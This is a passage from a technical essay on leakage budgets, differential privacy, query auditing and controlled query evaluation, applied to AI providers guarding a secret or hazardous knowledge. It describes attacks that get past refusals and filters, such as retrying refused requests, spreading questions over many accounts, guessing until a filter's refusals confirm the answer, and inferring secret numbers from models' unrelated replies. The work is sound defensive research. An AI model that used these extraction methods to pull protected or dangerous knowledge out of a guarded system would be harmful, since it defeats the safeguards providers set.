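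For example, if a policy refuses 1% of requests at random and an attacker needs four answers, the attacker gets all four on the first attempt 96% of the time. If the attacker retries each refused request once, this rises to 99.96%.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies that were meant to refuse at most 1% of the ordinary requests that resembled an attacker's, and at most 0.5% of other traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too much. An attacker who learned from which requests the policy allowed and blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. Randomised response with *t* at 0.2 avoids this result only by refusing 80% of requests, and even then an attacker usually needs no more than ten attempts. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as a reliable way to link accounts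 or a cost for opening new ones.

*A False Sense of Safety* suggested a less restrictive approach, which is to look for bottlenecks, meaning pieces of information that the adversary needs and does not already have. If the model stores the code as two random-looking numbers that the user has to add, the policy can withhold one of them and answer every other question. The code's four binary digits contain no such bottleneck, because withholding one digit still leaves the user with only two possible codes and an IIL of 1.5 bits.

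## Differential privacy and leakage budgets

A census office publishes statistics about a population and promises not to reveal any one person's answers. Each statistic is harmless on its own, but many combined may reveal those answers, so the office has a similar problem to an AI provider guarding a secret. Database researchers responded with the leakage budget, a limit on total leakage that each published statistic partly uses up.

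In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed why databases need a leakage budget. They modelled a database as a row of binary digits, one per person, where a 1 might mean that the person has a certain illness. A user names any group of people, and the database reports how many of them are ill, with some error.

If no report is wrong by more than E and a user has asked about every possible group, the user can look for any list of digits that fits all the reports to within E. This list may mark some ill people as healthy. The true count of ill people in that group is the group's size, while the list gives a count of 0. The database's report is within E of both numbers, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to healthy people whom the list marks as ill, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of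 up to 10, the user gets at least 960 of them right.

Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient method that needs far fewer questions. It works when the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of people, which is about 32 for a database of 1,000. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an article on this research, quotes the general lesson from a textbook by Dwork and Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

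### A cap on the adversary's odds

Differential privacy, which researchers developed a few years later, limits how much each answer can reveal and keeps count of the total. Its definition compares neighbouring databases, meaning two databases that differ in one person's record. In the form used by Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, a randomised policy M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

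Pr[M(*x*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(*x*′) ∈ *R*] + δ

for all neighbouring databases *x* and *x*′ and every set *R* of possible replies. When δ is 0, no reply can be more than e^ε times as likely under one database as under the other. For ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105.

To apply this to the secret code, treat the code as one person's record, so that any two codes are neighbours. Bayes' rule gives the user's odds between two codes *c* and *c*′ after a reply *y*:

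p(*c* | *y*) / p(*c*′ | *y*) = [p(*c*) / p(*c*′)] × [p(*y* | *c*) / p(*y* | *c*′)].

Differential privacy keeps the last factor between e^−ε and e^ε. One answer can therefore multiply the odds by at most e^ε, whatever the user believed beforehand.

A user who considers all sixteen codes equally likely gives the code 11 odds of 1 to 15. After answers with a total ε, the odds are at most e^ε to 15. For any prior *p*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, give the corresponding cap on the posterior as

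e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/*p*).

One answer at ε = 0.1 can raise the user's belief from 6.25% to at most 6.86%. Raising it to 50% requires multiplying the odds by 15. This takes a total ε of ln 15, or about 2.71, so the user needs at least 28 answers. Reaching 90% takes at least 50 answers.

A yes/no answer at ε = 0.1 is true only 52.5% of the time. A user who keeps asking whether the code is 11 reaches a probability of one half after 28 answers only if every reply is "yes". Even when the code is 11, the chance of that is about one in 70 million. On average, this user needs about 560 answers to reach that probability.

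Because the cap covers every reply and every prior, it also solves a problem with expected IIL. The log-ratio of posterior to prior can never exceed the total ε, so neither can IIL, whether the provider averages over the replies the user expects or the replies the model actually returns. A differentially private policy therefore gives the provider a limit on the right quantity, and that limit adds up across answers. Randomised response with an empty reply is not differentially private when δ is 0, because the reply "11" is possible only when the code is 11.

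### Adding up a hundred answers

Under the basic composition theorem, the ε's of separate answers add up. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10, which would allow the user's belief in the true code to rise from 1/16 to 99.9%.

The advanced composition theorem, which Rogers and colleagues credit to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), gives a lower total for long series. Noisy answers sometimes point towards the true code and sometimes away from it, so their effects partly cancel. In exchange for a small probability δ that the leakage is higher, *k* answers that each satisfy ε with no δ of their own have a total of

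*k*ε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)).

The first term covers the average drift towards the truth. The second covers random variation around that average and grows only with the square root of *k*. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the terms are 1.05 and 5.26, so the total is about 6.3. The last column of the table uses the lower of the two totals and ignores δ.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 | Basic total | Advanced total | Highest possible belief in the true code, from 1/16 |
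|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 28 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | over 99.9% |

Advanced composition improves the bound only from the 35th answer on, and by then a secret this small has little guaranteed protection left. If the code is 11, a typical user who asks 100 times whether it is 11 will end up assigning that a probability of only about 10%. The guarantee is much weaker because it also has to cover users whose answers happen to reveal more.

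The δ also needs care, because it can hide rare disclosures just as an average can. A policy that outputs the whole code one time in a million, and otherwise outputs nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

### Filters and odometers

Both theorems allow a user to choose each question after seeing the earlier replies, but someone has to fix the number of answers and the ε of each in advance. This is unrealistic for a conversation, where the user decides when to stop and may want some answers to be more accurate than others.

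Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a budget and signals after each answer whether to continue or halt. With high probability, it signals a halt before the leakage exceeds the budget. A privacy odometer has no preset limit and shows an upper bound on the leakage so far. With high probability, that bound is correct at every point in the series.

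With basic composition, both tools can simply add up the privacy losses. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a system for tracking privacy loss as a program runs, notes that choosing the parameters along the way then adds no extra loss. For the code, a filter with a budget of 2.7 could allow 27 answers at ε = 0.1, or one answer that is true three times in four, which uses ln 3 (about 1.1) of the budget, followed by sixteen at 0.1.

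Addition is not enough for advanced composition, because the leakage fluctuates from answer to answer and a user who can stop at any time can stop at the moment that favors them most. Rogers and colleagues proved that a filter can still match the growth rate of the advanced theorem, with somewhat worse constants. An odometer sometimes has to give a looser bound, because the bound must hold at every moment. A provider that only wants to cut users off at a limit can use a filter and avoid the looser bound.

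### General facts and false answers

Differential privacy hides what is particular to one person but deliberately allows general facts to be learned. The usual example is a study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads it will consider every smoker a higher risk, including those who weren't in the study. Differential privacy does not count this as leakage, because the study would have reached the same conclusion if any one participant had been left out.

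Dangerous knowledge consists of general facts. A model trained with differential privacy for each document could still explain a process that many documents describe. The protection weakens with every copy, so if ε is 0.1 for a single document, it is 5 for a fact that appears in 50 documents. Swanberg and colleagues similarly warn that the standard guarantee breaks down when people's records are correlated.

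The provider could instead define neighbours as two worlds in which the dangerous fact differs. This works for the code because nothing else depends on it. But if a metal melted at a different temperature, much of chemistry would also be different, and the definition doesn't specify which other answers should change.

A more practical difficulty is that noise works less well for factual answers than for counts. To protect a count, a database can add a random number that is typically about 1/ε in size. At ε = 0.1 the error is around 10, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000 people. A factual answer doesn't allow such a small error. If a policy had to name one of the sixteen codes at ε = 0.1, it would name a false one at least 93% of the time, and a benign user who asked the same question would get the same false code. The alternative is to refuse to answer, whichever code is correct.

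Language models already choose their words partly at random, and Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, worked out how much protection this provides. They studied AI agents that answer questions from a company's database. Suppose that changing one record changes the model's score for any possible next word by at most Δ. For a reply of L tokens (words or parts of words), they proved that

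ε ≤ 2ΔL / T,

where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random.

For a reply of 100 tokens at a temperature of 1, an ε of 0.1 would require Δ to be at most 0.0005. A record relevant to the question will usually change the scores by far more. If Δ were 1, keeping ε at 0.1 would require a temperature of 2,000, and the model would pick its words almost at random. Yang and Zhu prove a guarantee, but it depends on a limit on Δ that they assume and do not enforce.

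### Noise on related answers

Composition requires fresh, independent noise in each answer, and an ε that measures how well the answer distinguishes between possible secrets. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) shows that the stated ε can be too low if a system sets the noise for each released value separately and ignores how the values are related. Suppose a system adds enough noise to the code that the ε between neighbouring numbers, such as 11 and 12, is at most 0.1. If it then adds noise of the same size to the square of the code, the ε of that answer can reach 2.3, because the squares of 11 and 12 are 23 apart. For common medical formulas, Anshumaan and colleagues found that the real ε could be over 100 times the stated one.

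Their remedy, RootGuard, adds noise to the original values once and calculates every later answer from the noisy copies. It relies on the post-processing rule, which says that anything calculated from a differentially private result, without going back to the data, uses no more of the budget. For the code, the system might draw 9 as a stand-in and answer every question as if the code were 9. At ε = 1, the stand-in would be the true code at most 15% of the time. Asking more questions, or using more accounts, would only confirm the stand-in.

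In tests on medical data, a simulated attacker repeated each request up to 16 times. The error in the attacker's estimates fell from 21.8% to 6.2% against independent noise, but did not change against RootGuard. At ε = 0.1, RootGuard also kept the results of the medical calculations more accurate, with an average error of 7.8% compared with 20.3%. However, Anshumaan and colleagues assume that the system identifies sensitive values perfectly.

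Adding noise is a sensible way to protect a blood test result, since a slightly wrong value often leads to the same diagnosis. To protect general knowledge this way, a provider would have to maintain a consistent false account of part of a subject, which students might believe and adversaries could check against a textbook. Models also answer most related questions without deliberate noise. If such an answer would be impossible under some other value of the secret, no finite ε bounds what it leaks.

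### Pufferfish and the choice of secrets

Pufferfish privacy, which Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, lets the provider choose what to protect. The provider lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, and a set of priors that adversaries might hold. For every listed pair *s* and *s*′, every reply *y* and every prior θ that considers both secrets possible, the policy must satisfy

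p(*y* | *s*, θ) ≤ e^ε × p(*y* | *s*′, θ).

Pufferfish suits dangerous knowledge better than ordinary differential privacy does because the secret it protects can be a general conclusion. It resembles the definition by Glukhov and colleagues, which uses forbidden answers and a set of priors, but it limits the leakage from every reply rather than the average leakage.

Pufferfish's weakness is composition. When the secret is whether two committee members voted the same way, an exact report of either vote satisfies Pufferfish with ε = 0 for a user who knows neither, yet the two reports together reveal the secret. The provider can fix this by expanding the set of beliefs it protects against to include every belief that earlier answers could have produced. But the set then includes the belief of someone who already knows the first vote, and no finite ε allows an exact report of the second. Ordinary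 differential privacy avoids the problem in the same way, since it protects each record even from a person who knows all the others. Pufferfish needs less noise only while the adversary doesn't know related facts, and a model that answers questions keeps supplying them.

In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) call composition the most important technical gap in their field. An agent may retrieve a document, query a database and send a message, each under a different kind of protection. Nobody has a general method for combining these protections into one guarantee for the whole task.

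### A ledger with a proven limit

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a leakage budget that works for ordinary text, though in a narrower setting. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a large model in the cloud receives only the question. The cloud model proposes probabilities for each next word. The device shifts them towards what the document supports, picks a word, and sends back only the text of the answer.

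A ledger adds up, word by word, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shifted probabilities and a public reference that the device calculates from the cloud's proposal alone. When the budget runs out, the device stops shifting the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues proved that everything the cloud receives then carries at most the budgeted number of nats about the document, and that the limit for several answers is the sum of their budgets. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats, and a budget of 4 nats limits the chance of guessing it to 34%. By the same formula, a budget of 0.73 nats would keep the chance of guessing the sixteen-value code at or below one half.

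The system was tested on mathematical word problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model. With no limit on the budget, the cloud model's help raised a small model's accuracy from 41% to 83% and used an average of 52 to 72 nats per answer. With budgets of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers. A 16-nat budget is therefore too small to help with these problems but larger than the information in a six-digit code. In a separate test, budgets of 4 and 16 nats kept a planted code out of the answers, but the theorem does not guarantee this at 16 nats.

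A provider could try to adapt the ledger by using a model without dangerous knowledge as the public reference. The reference would have to lack that knowledge completely, which is hard to establish. Every other improvement over the reference, such as better advice about a permitted subject, would also count against the budget, so benign users would exhaust it too.

### Who holds the budget

A leakage budget has to apply to a specific unit, and the session is the simplest choice because the provider can see everything said in it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a system that gives each conversation a running risk score. The score rises as the conversation drifts from its original purpose, as sensitive details accumulate, and as the model becomes more willing to comply. The system intervenes when the score passes a threshold.

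Their scorer, trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 0.919 on attacks written by people, where guessing would score 0.5. A general filter model scored 0.997 on the same conversations. These scores measure how well each system recognises conversations that resemble attacks, not how much the user has learned, so neither result sets a limit on leakage. In some of the synthetic tests, harmless conversations about people such as Marie Curie scored higher for accumulated details than the harmful ones because they contained more names that the system recognised.

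A session budget also resets with every new session. In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) instead kept a ledger for each learner using a homework tutor that should help with a problem without giving away the answer. The ledger records which solution steps the tutor has revealed, and a program works out what else the learner could now derive. The program withholds any reply that would let the learner reach the final answer, or more than half of the steps he or she has not already completed independently.

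The most effective trick against the tutor was to ask for a full solution to a "practice" problem that was the same as the homework but with different numbers. The table shows the results for one of two small language models, on 60 problems with scripted learners.

| Safeguard | Cheating with a practice problem succeeds | Cheating by splitting the steps over sessions succeeds | Honest learners finish |
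|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checks each reply | 100% | 21% | 98% |
| Keeps a record for each session | 100% | 7% | 98% |
| Keeps a record for each learner | 18% | 7% | 98% |

Muttineni and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. The program failed to recognise 18% of the practice problems as copies of the homework, and the remaining leakage closely followed these failures. The ledger did not improve on the session record when learners split the steps, perhaps because each problem had only four. In a simulation with longer problems, it reduced successful cheating from 33.8% to 24.6%. Lowering the limit from half of the steps to a quarter reduced cheating further, to 13.6%, but the share of problems that weaker honest learners finished fell from 94.0% to 85.9%.

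Honest users can also exhaust a budget through ordinary work. *PlanTwin* (2026) sets a budget for how much an AI agent may disclose to a cloud model about each object it handles, such as a file. Over a series of 58 tasks, the agent used up these budgets in all ten areas of work. Average plan quality hardly changed, but the score for coding, where the agent repeatedly returned to the same objects, fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

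An adversary can open more accounts. If each account gets ten answers about the code at ε = 0.1, the adversary's belief can rise to at most 15% with one account, 57% with three, and 99.9% with ten.

The provider could give the whole public a single budget. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this choice for web browsers, which are about to adopt a standard for measuring how well advertisements work. The draft standard gave each website its own privacy budget for what it learns about a person. Tholoniat and colleagues proved that a site can learn more than its budget allows, even when sites do not share their results, because what one site learns can affect which advertisements people see, and those views become part of the data that other sites measure. Adding a shared limit creates another problem, because a site whose question is blocked can learn something about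 what the others have asked.

The first problem does not affect a fixed secret such as the code, which stays the same whoever asks about it. The second could affect a provider that limits each account and also sets a shared limit for all accounts.

A single shared budget gives a valid guarantee, but anyone can drain it. With a budget of 2.7 for the code, the first 27 answers at ε = 0.1 would use it up, so a vandal with a few fake accounts could leave nothing for other users. Tholoniat and colleagues propose a system, Big Bird, that prevents this with quotas tied to real actions, such as visiting a site or buying something, so an attacker gains little by setting up more fake sites. They proved that total leakage stays within the budget and that the quotas limit the damage from draining. The draft standard has adopted Big Bird.

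AI providers have no equally good sign of genuine use, since typing a question takes almost no effort. They would need to verify identities or charge for accounts, much as Sun and colleagues concluded.

Browsers can also renew the budget regularly, such as every week, because each week brings new data, but a dangerous fact stays the same. If the provider gave the public a fresh budget of ε = 1 for the code each month, a person who collected all the answers could reach a belief of 15% after one month, 33% after two and 57% after three. The provider could keep the original limit by renewing the budget only when the code changed.

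## What a refusal reveals

Database researchers found decades ago that a user who knows why a system refuses to answer can often infer the answer from the refusal. This matters for providers that use a leakage budget or randomised response, because they withhold some answers and assume that doing so reveals nothing.

A refusal can itself disclose a secret. This can happen in query auditing, where a system compares each new question with the answers it has already given and denies any question whose answer would disclose a secret. Suppose a database holds three different numbers, one per person, and must keep each person's number secret. A user asks for the largest of the three and learns that it is 9, then asks for the largest of the first two. If that is also 9, the system can answer, because the user still can't tell which of the two people has the 9. If it is lower, the answer would show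 that the third person has the 9, so the system denies the question. But because the system denies the question only in this case, the denial also shows that the third person has the 9.

In a table of 300 different numbers in random order, a user could repeat this with 100 separate groups of three. The largest number comes third in about a third of the groups, so the user can expect about 33 denials, each of which discloses somebody's exact number.

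One denial can even disclose several numbers. UT Austin's course slides *Query Auditing* credit an example to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The answer would reveal every number only if it were 5, because all three would then have to be 5. If the system denies the question for that reason, the user learns that all three are 5.

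### Refusals that the user could have predicted

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the system should decide whether to deny a question without looking at the data, using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. The user also has all of these, so they could run the same procedure and predict (or simulate) every denial.

It takes only a few lines to prove that such denials leak nothing. Write *s* for a possible value of the secret, *h* for the history of questions and answers, *q* for the new question and *d* for a denial. Because the system does not look at the secret, p(*d* | *s*, *h*, *q*) is the same for every *s* that fits the history, and so it equals p(*d* | *h*, *q*). Bayes' rule then gives

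p(*s* | *d*, *h*, *q*) = p(*s* | *h*, *q*) × p(*d* | *s*, *h*, *q*) / p(*d* | *h*, *q*) = p(*s* | *h*, *q*).

The denial leaves the user's belief unchanged, so the leakage is zero whether the provider measures it by the log-ratio, IIL or mutual information. The proof also covers a system that sometimes denies questions at random, as long as the randomness is independent of the secret. It does not cover the answers the system gives, which leak as much as they would without any denials.

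The drawback is that the system has to deny a question if the answer would disclose a secret under any data consistent with the history. In the three-number example, it must always deny the question about the first two, although the true answer would have been harmless two times in three.

The waste can be much greater. Suppose the policy for the secret code only forbids answers that identify the code, and a user asks whether it is 11. Only "yes" would identify the code. A system that looks at the code denies the question only when the code is 11, so the denial means "yes". A simulatable system denies the question whatever the code is, which is needless for fifteen of the sixteen possible codes. Either system can safely answer whether the code is 8 or more, because neither answer identifies the code. Needless denials are most common for questions that test a specific guess, where one unlikely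 answer is dangerous and all the others are harmless.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes instead that the system work out what each denial reveals and account for that when deciding whether to answer later questions. This can help when a denial reveals only part of a secret. With the three numbers, though, the first denial already reveals the 9, so the system would have to deny the question even when the answer would be harmless.

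An auditor that prevents only exact disclosure also meets a weak standard, because it would let the user narrow the code down to 10 or 11, for example. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* adopts a stricter standard called full deniability, under which the user must learn nothing about the sensitive data.

### Refusing, lying and doing both

Controlled query evaluation applies the same reasoning to facts expressed in logic. The idea goes back to Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, who in 1983 studied how a system can refuse questions without the refusals revealing secrets.

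*Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, describes a system that keeps a log of everything the user is likely to know, including general knowledge the user had at the start. It also holds a list of potential secrets, such as the statement that a certain job applicant has cancer. If the applicant is healthy, the system may say so. Before each reply, a component called the censor checks whether the log and the answer together would imply a secret. The system is safe if, for every secret, another possible database in which that secret is false would have produced the same replies. Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's rules.

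If the censor refused to discuss cancer only for applicants who have it, every refusal would reveal that the applicant has cancer. It therefore has to refuse for healthy applicants too. The same applies to any truthful system, because refusing only when the true answer would disclose a secret also discloses the secret.

Even an honest "I don't know" can reveal a secret, because a user may be able to work out that the database would lack a certain record only if the secret were true. Biskup and Weibert therefore designed a censor that refuses in three further situations where the answer looks harmless, and they proved that no safe censor of this kind can refuse in fewer situations.

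The system could also lie instead of refusing. If it always says that an applicant does not have cancer, a user who knows this rule learns nothing from the reply, and a user who doesn't know it never notices that information was withheld. Biskup and Weibert prefer refusal for places such as hospitals, where staff need to rely on every answer.

Lies also have to stay consistent. Suppose the code is 11, the policy forbids revealing only that code, and the system falsely says that the code is not 11. If the user then asks for the four binary digits and gets true answers, the digits give 11. The contradiction exposes the lie, and a user who knows which code the policy protects can tell which answer was false. To prevent this, the system must also lie about at least one digit. If it lies only about whether the code is odd, its answers imply 10, and every later answer must match. RootGuard keeps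 its answers consistent by calculating them all from a single stand-in value.

A system that can lie but not refuse may also run out of safe lies. Suppose the policy forbids revealing both 10 and 11, and the user has already received true answers to the first three questions about the code's digits. The code must now be 10 or 11. If the user asks whether it is odd, "yes" implies 11 and "no" implies 10. The system should have lied earlier, for instance by answering the third question as if the code were 8 or 9. It therefore has to protect the statement "the code is 10 or 11" as an additional secret, which requires more lies.

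A system that can refuse as well as lie can protect secrets more easily. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) brought refusing, lying and a combination of the two into one framework. Their second paper that year, *Controlled Query Evaluation for Known Policies by Combining Lying and Refusal*, developed the combination. The system lies when the truth would disclose a secret and the lie would not, and refuses when both would. It would refuse the last question about the code whether the answer was 10 or 11, so the refusal doesn't help the user tell which it is.

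This guarantees only that the user can never be certain, which is much weaker than a limit on IIL. A user who is 99% sure that an applicant has cancer can still imagine a database in which the applicant is healthy, so the system counts as safe. Researchers continue to extend the framework in other directions, and AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024), for example, describes richer rules for stating what the system must protect.

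### Refusals by language models

*No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy* (2020) counts the separation of the censor from the data as an advantage of controlled query evaluation. AI providers create a similar separation when they put a filter around a model. The filter can judge the user's question, the model's reply or both.

If the decision to refuse depends only on the question, the user learns nothing about the answer from a refusal, for the same reason as in simulatable auditing. If a user asks whether the code is 11 and finds that the provider blocks every question about the code, the user has learned only that the subject is off limits.

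A filter that looks only at the question can still reveal the answer if the people who wrote its rules used the answer. Suppose an engineer who knows the code is 11 sets the filter to block any question containing that number. A user who tries all sixteen numbers can find the code by seeing which one the filter blocks. A provider takes the same risk if its experts work out which ideas in a dangerous field are sound and block only those. Blocking the unsound ideas as well would remove the clue, but it would also hinder more benign users.

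If a filter reads each reply and blocks only the hazardous ones, a refusal reveals that the blocked reply was hazardous, just as a refusal from an auditor that looks at the data reveals something about the data. Glukhov and colleagues' early filter model cannot represent this leak, because it treats a sentence such as "I am unable to answer" as permissible whatever text it replaced.

Suppose a user asks whether the code is 11, and the filter is meant to block "yes" and let "no" through. Real filters make mistakes, so let β be the share of hazardous replies the filter blocks and α the share of harmless replies it blocks by accident. By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the user's odds that the answer is "yes" by β/α. The table shows the result for a novice, who considers all sixteen codes equally likely, and for a user who has narrowed the code down to 10 or 11.

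| Share of "yes" replies blocked (β) | Share of "no" replies blocked (α) | Novice's belief in 11 after a refusal | Belief of the user choosing between two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 1% | 86% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 6.25% | 50% |

The perfect filter in the top row gives no protection, since the user learns 0.34 bits on average with or without it. In general, the better a filter distinguishes hazardous replies from harmless ones, the more each refusal reveals. A refusal reveals nothing only if the filter blocks harmless replies at the same rate as hazardous ones.

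Most filters probably leak less than this suggests, because they have less expert knowledge. A filter model that looks for text resembling dangerous instructions will often block incorrect instructions as readily as correct ones, in which case α is close to β for a user who wants to know which instructions work. A provider could reduce needless refusals by giving the filter expert knowledge, but a user with a list of guesses could then use its refusals to find the right one.

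### Filters as side channels

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of leakage in working systems. In the paper, a side channel is anything in the system around a model that lets an attacker learn far more than the model alone would reveal. The term comes from computer security, where attackers have learned secrets from error messages and from how long a calculation takes.

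Some of the side channels that Debenedetti and colleagues describe come from filters that prevent a model from copying its training data word for word. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with millions of users, had such a filter. If a model with this filter writes a passage, that passage cannot have been in the training data. They turned this into a nearly perfect test for whether a passage was in the data, and used it to work out when GitHub had stopped collecting Copilot's training data. They also recovered private cryptographic keys from the training data of a public language model, and showed that this is possible even for keys the model has not memorised, which would have been much safer without the filter.

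A defence against sabotage had a similar effect. Some systems that train a model across many people's devices reduce the influence of participants whose contributions look too alike, since these may come from one attacker. In a small test, Debenedetti and colleagues used this defence to tell whether a particular person was taking part, and were right 85% of the time. Without exploiting the defence, even an attacker with unrealistically good information was right only 67.5% of the time.

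To stop people from spreading questions over several accounts, a provider has to combine information from different users. This is one of the more promising remedies for cumulative leakage, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the filter's refusals can then reveal what other users have asked. A provider could therefore compromise its customers' privacy while trying to protect dangerous knowledge. Tholoniat and colleagues later dealt with a similar problem in shared privacy budgets for web browsers.

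Providers still have good reason to filter hazardous replies, even though a refusal can confirm a guess the user already had. Without a filter, a model could explain the whole matter to someone who had no idea. Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about removing repeated passages from training data. They found that doing so opens a side channel and can even break the guarantee of differential privacy, but they still recommend it because models memorise repeated passages so easily.

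The 2023 experiments concern what was in the training data, not whether a dangerous claim is true. The same logic would apply to a provider that blocks replies that match a list of hazardous texts, because any reply that gets through is not on the list. How much an adversary could learn this way would depend on how precise the list is, and the experiments did not measure that.

### When a safe string is safe

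Randomised response depends on a safe string, such as an empty reply, that Glukhov and colleagues assume leaks nothing. The assumption is correct if the probability of receiving the string is the same for every possible value of the secret. A policy meets this condition if it decides at random whether to refuse, without looking at the answer, and gives the same empty reply each time it refuses.

The condition fails if users can receive an empty reply for another reason. Suppose the policy returns the model's real reply one time in five and an empty reply otherwise, but a separate filter also replaces "yes" with an empty reply when a user asks whether the code is 11. The reply is then always empty if the code is 11, and empty 80% of the time if it is not. One empty reply raises the probability a novice assigns to 11 only from 6.25% to 7.7%. If the policy makes a new random choice each time,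 ten empty replies in a row raise it to 38% and twenty to 85%.

The condition also fails if the chance of withholding an answer depends on its content. If the provider always returned harmless answers but returned hazardous ones only one time in five, any empty reply would prove that the answer was hazardous. Glukhov and colleagues avoid this with a formula that sets one probability for all questions, based on the worst of them.

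Finally, the refusal string has to be the same every time. If a model writes its own refusals, their length, wording or tone may vary with the topic. Partial refusals are an obvious example, but the differences can be much subtler.

### Secrets that models did not write down

Two studies from 2026 measured how much a model's text reveals about a secret that the text never mentions. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, eight models had to protect a secret number, and together they refused all 160 direct requests for it. An adversary trained on a model's writing instead tried to infer the number from that model's replies to unrelated requests.

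The adversary recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered the whole of a four-digit number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini, while guessing would succeed one time in 10,000. By the exact form of Fano's inequality, an 82% success rate requires the adversary to have learned at least 10.2 of the 13.3 bits in a four-digit number. For eight-digit numbers, the adversary got 41% of the digits right with Gemini, compared with 10% by guessing. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked much less about long numbers.

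These are best-case results for the adversary. For each model and length of number, the study reports the combination of request type and reply count that worked best, tested on about a hundred secrets. Choosing the best of many inflates the figures a little, but not nearly enough to explain 82%.

The models leaked the number they were protecting because they avoided writing it. As with Copilot's filter, an adversary could use what the system never wrote as a clue. The more a model avoided its number, the more it leaked (a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models). A detailed confidentiality policy increased the leakage. The adversary got 5.4% of Opus's digits right under a single short instruction, which is below chance, and 64.3% under a long policy.

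The study also tested a more natural kind of secret, such as whether a user has a certain health condition, and found leakage, though far less than for numbers. Opus had access to people's personal details and wrote routine text for them, which the adversary then read. The adversary detected 14.0% of the true facts while wrongly reporting 2.4% of the false ones. An ordinary language model that judged the same text by its meaning detected 8.2% at the same false-alarm rate.

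*Can You Keep a Secret?*, the study of secret words and stories, needed no specially trained adversary. A model read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main test, each model read its own stories. The writers had been told either not to mention or hint at the word or, more strictly, to avoid everything associated with it.

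| Model | Correct choices, plain instruction | Correct choices, stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score far below 50% is also a leak. When Opus had to hide the word "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. A reader who knows that the model steers away from the secret word can reverse every choice, which turns GPT-5.4's score of 8.8% into 91.2%. If the errors fall evenly on both stories, GPT-5.4 leaks about 0.57 bits per choice when it tries harder to hide the word, compared with 0.02 bits under the plain instruction.

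The stronger instruction did help against readers who had to name the word without a list of options. With up to twenty guesses, they named 45 of 210 words under the plain instruction and only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Defending against an adversary who has a shortlist requires a different approach from defending against one who doesn't, so a provider that tests against only one kind of adversary may choose the wrong instruction.

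Giving the model a second word to concentrate on hid the real word fairly well for some models. With Llama, the real word became undetectable (51%) while readers found the decoy 71% of the time, which is much like a consistent lie.

Short jokes appeared to leak nothing, because the models reused a few stock jokes. Opus told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words, which makes that joke almost a safe string. For the other four words, it told the joke it also used when it had no secret. If it always matched the same words to the same jokes, someone who knew the matching would learn an average of 0.84 bits about the secret word from the joke. The readers in the study did not know the matching, so their failure does not show that the jokes were safe.

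### Why hazardous knowledge is different

In both studies, researchers put the secret in the model's instructions, where they could change it at will. An adversary with a copy of the model can do the same and learn how its writing differs when the secret is 11 rather than 12. Hazardous knowledge, however, comes from the model's training and is the same in every conversation. To infer it from the style of a story, an adversary would have to know how the model would write if the facts of chemistry were different, which nobody can test.

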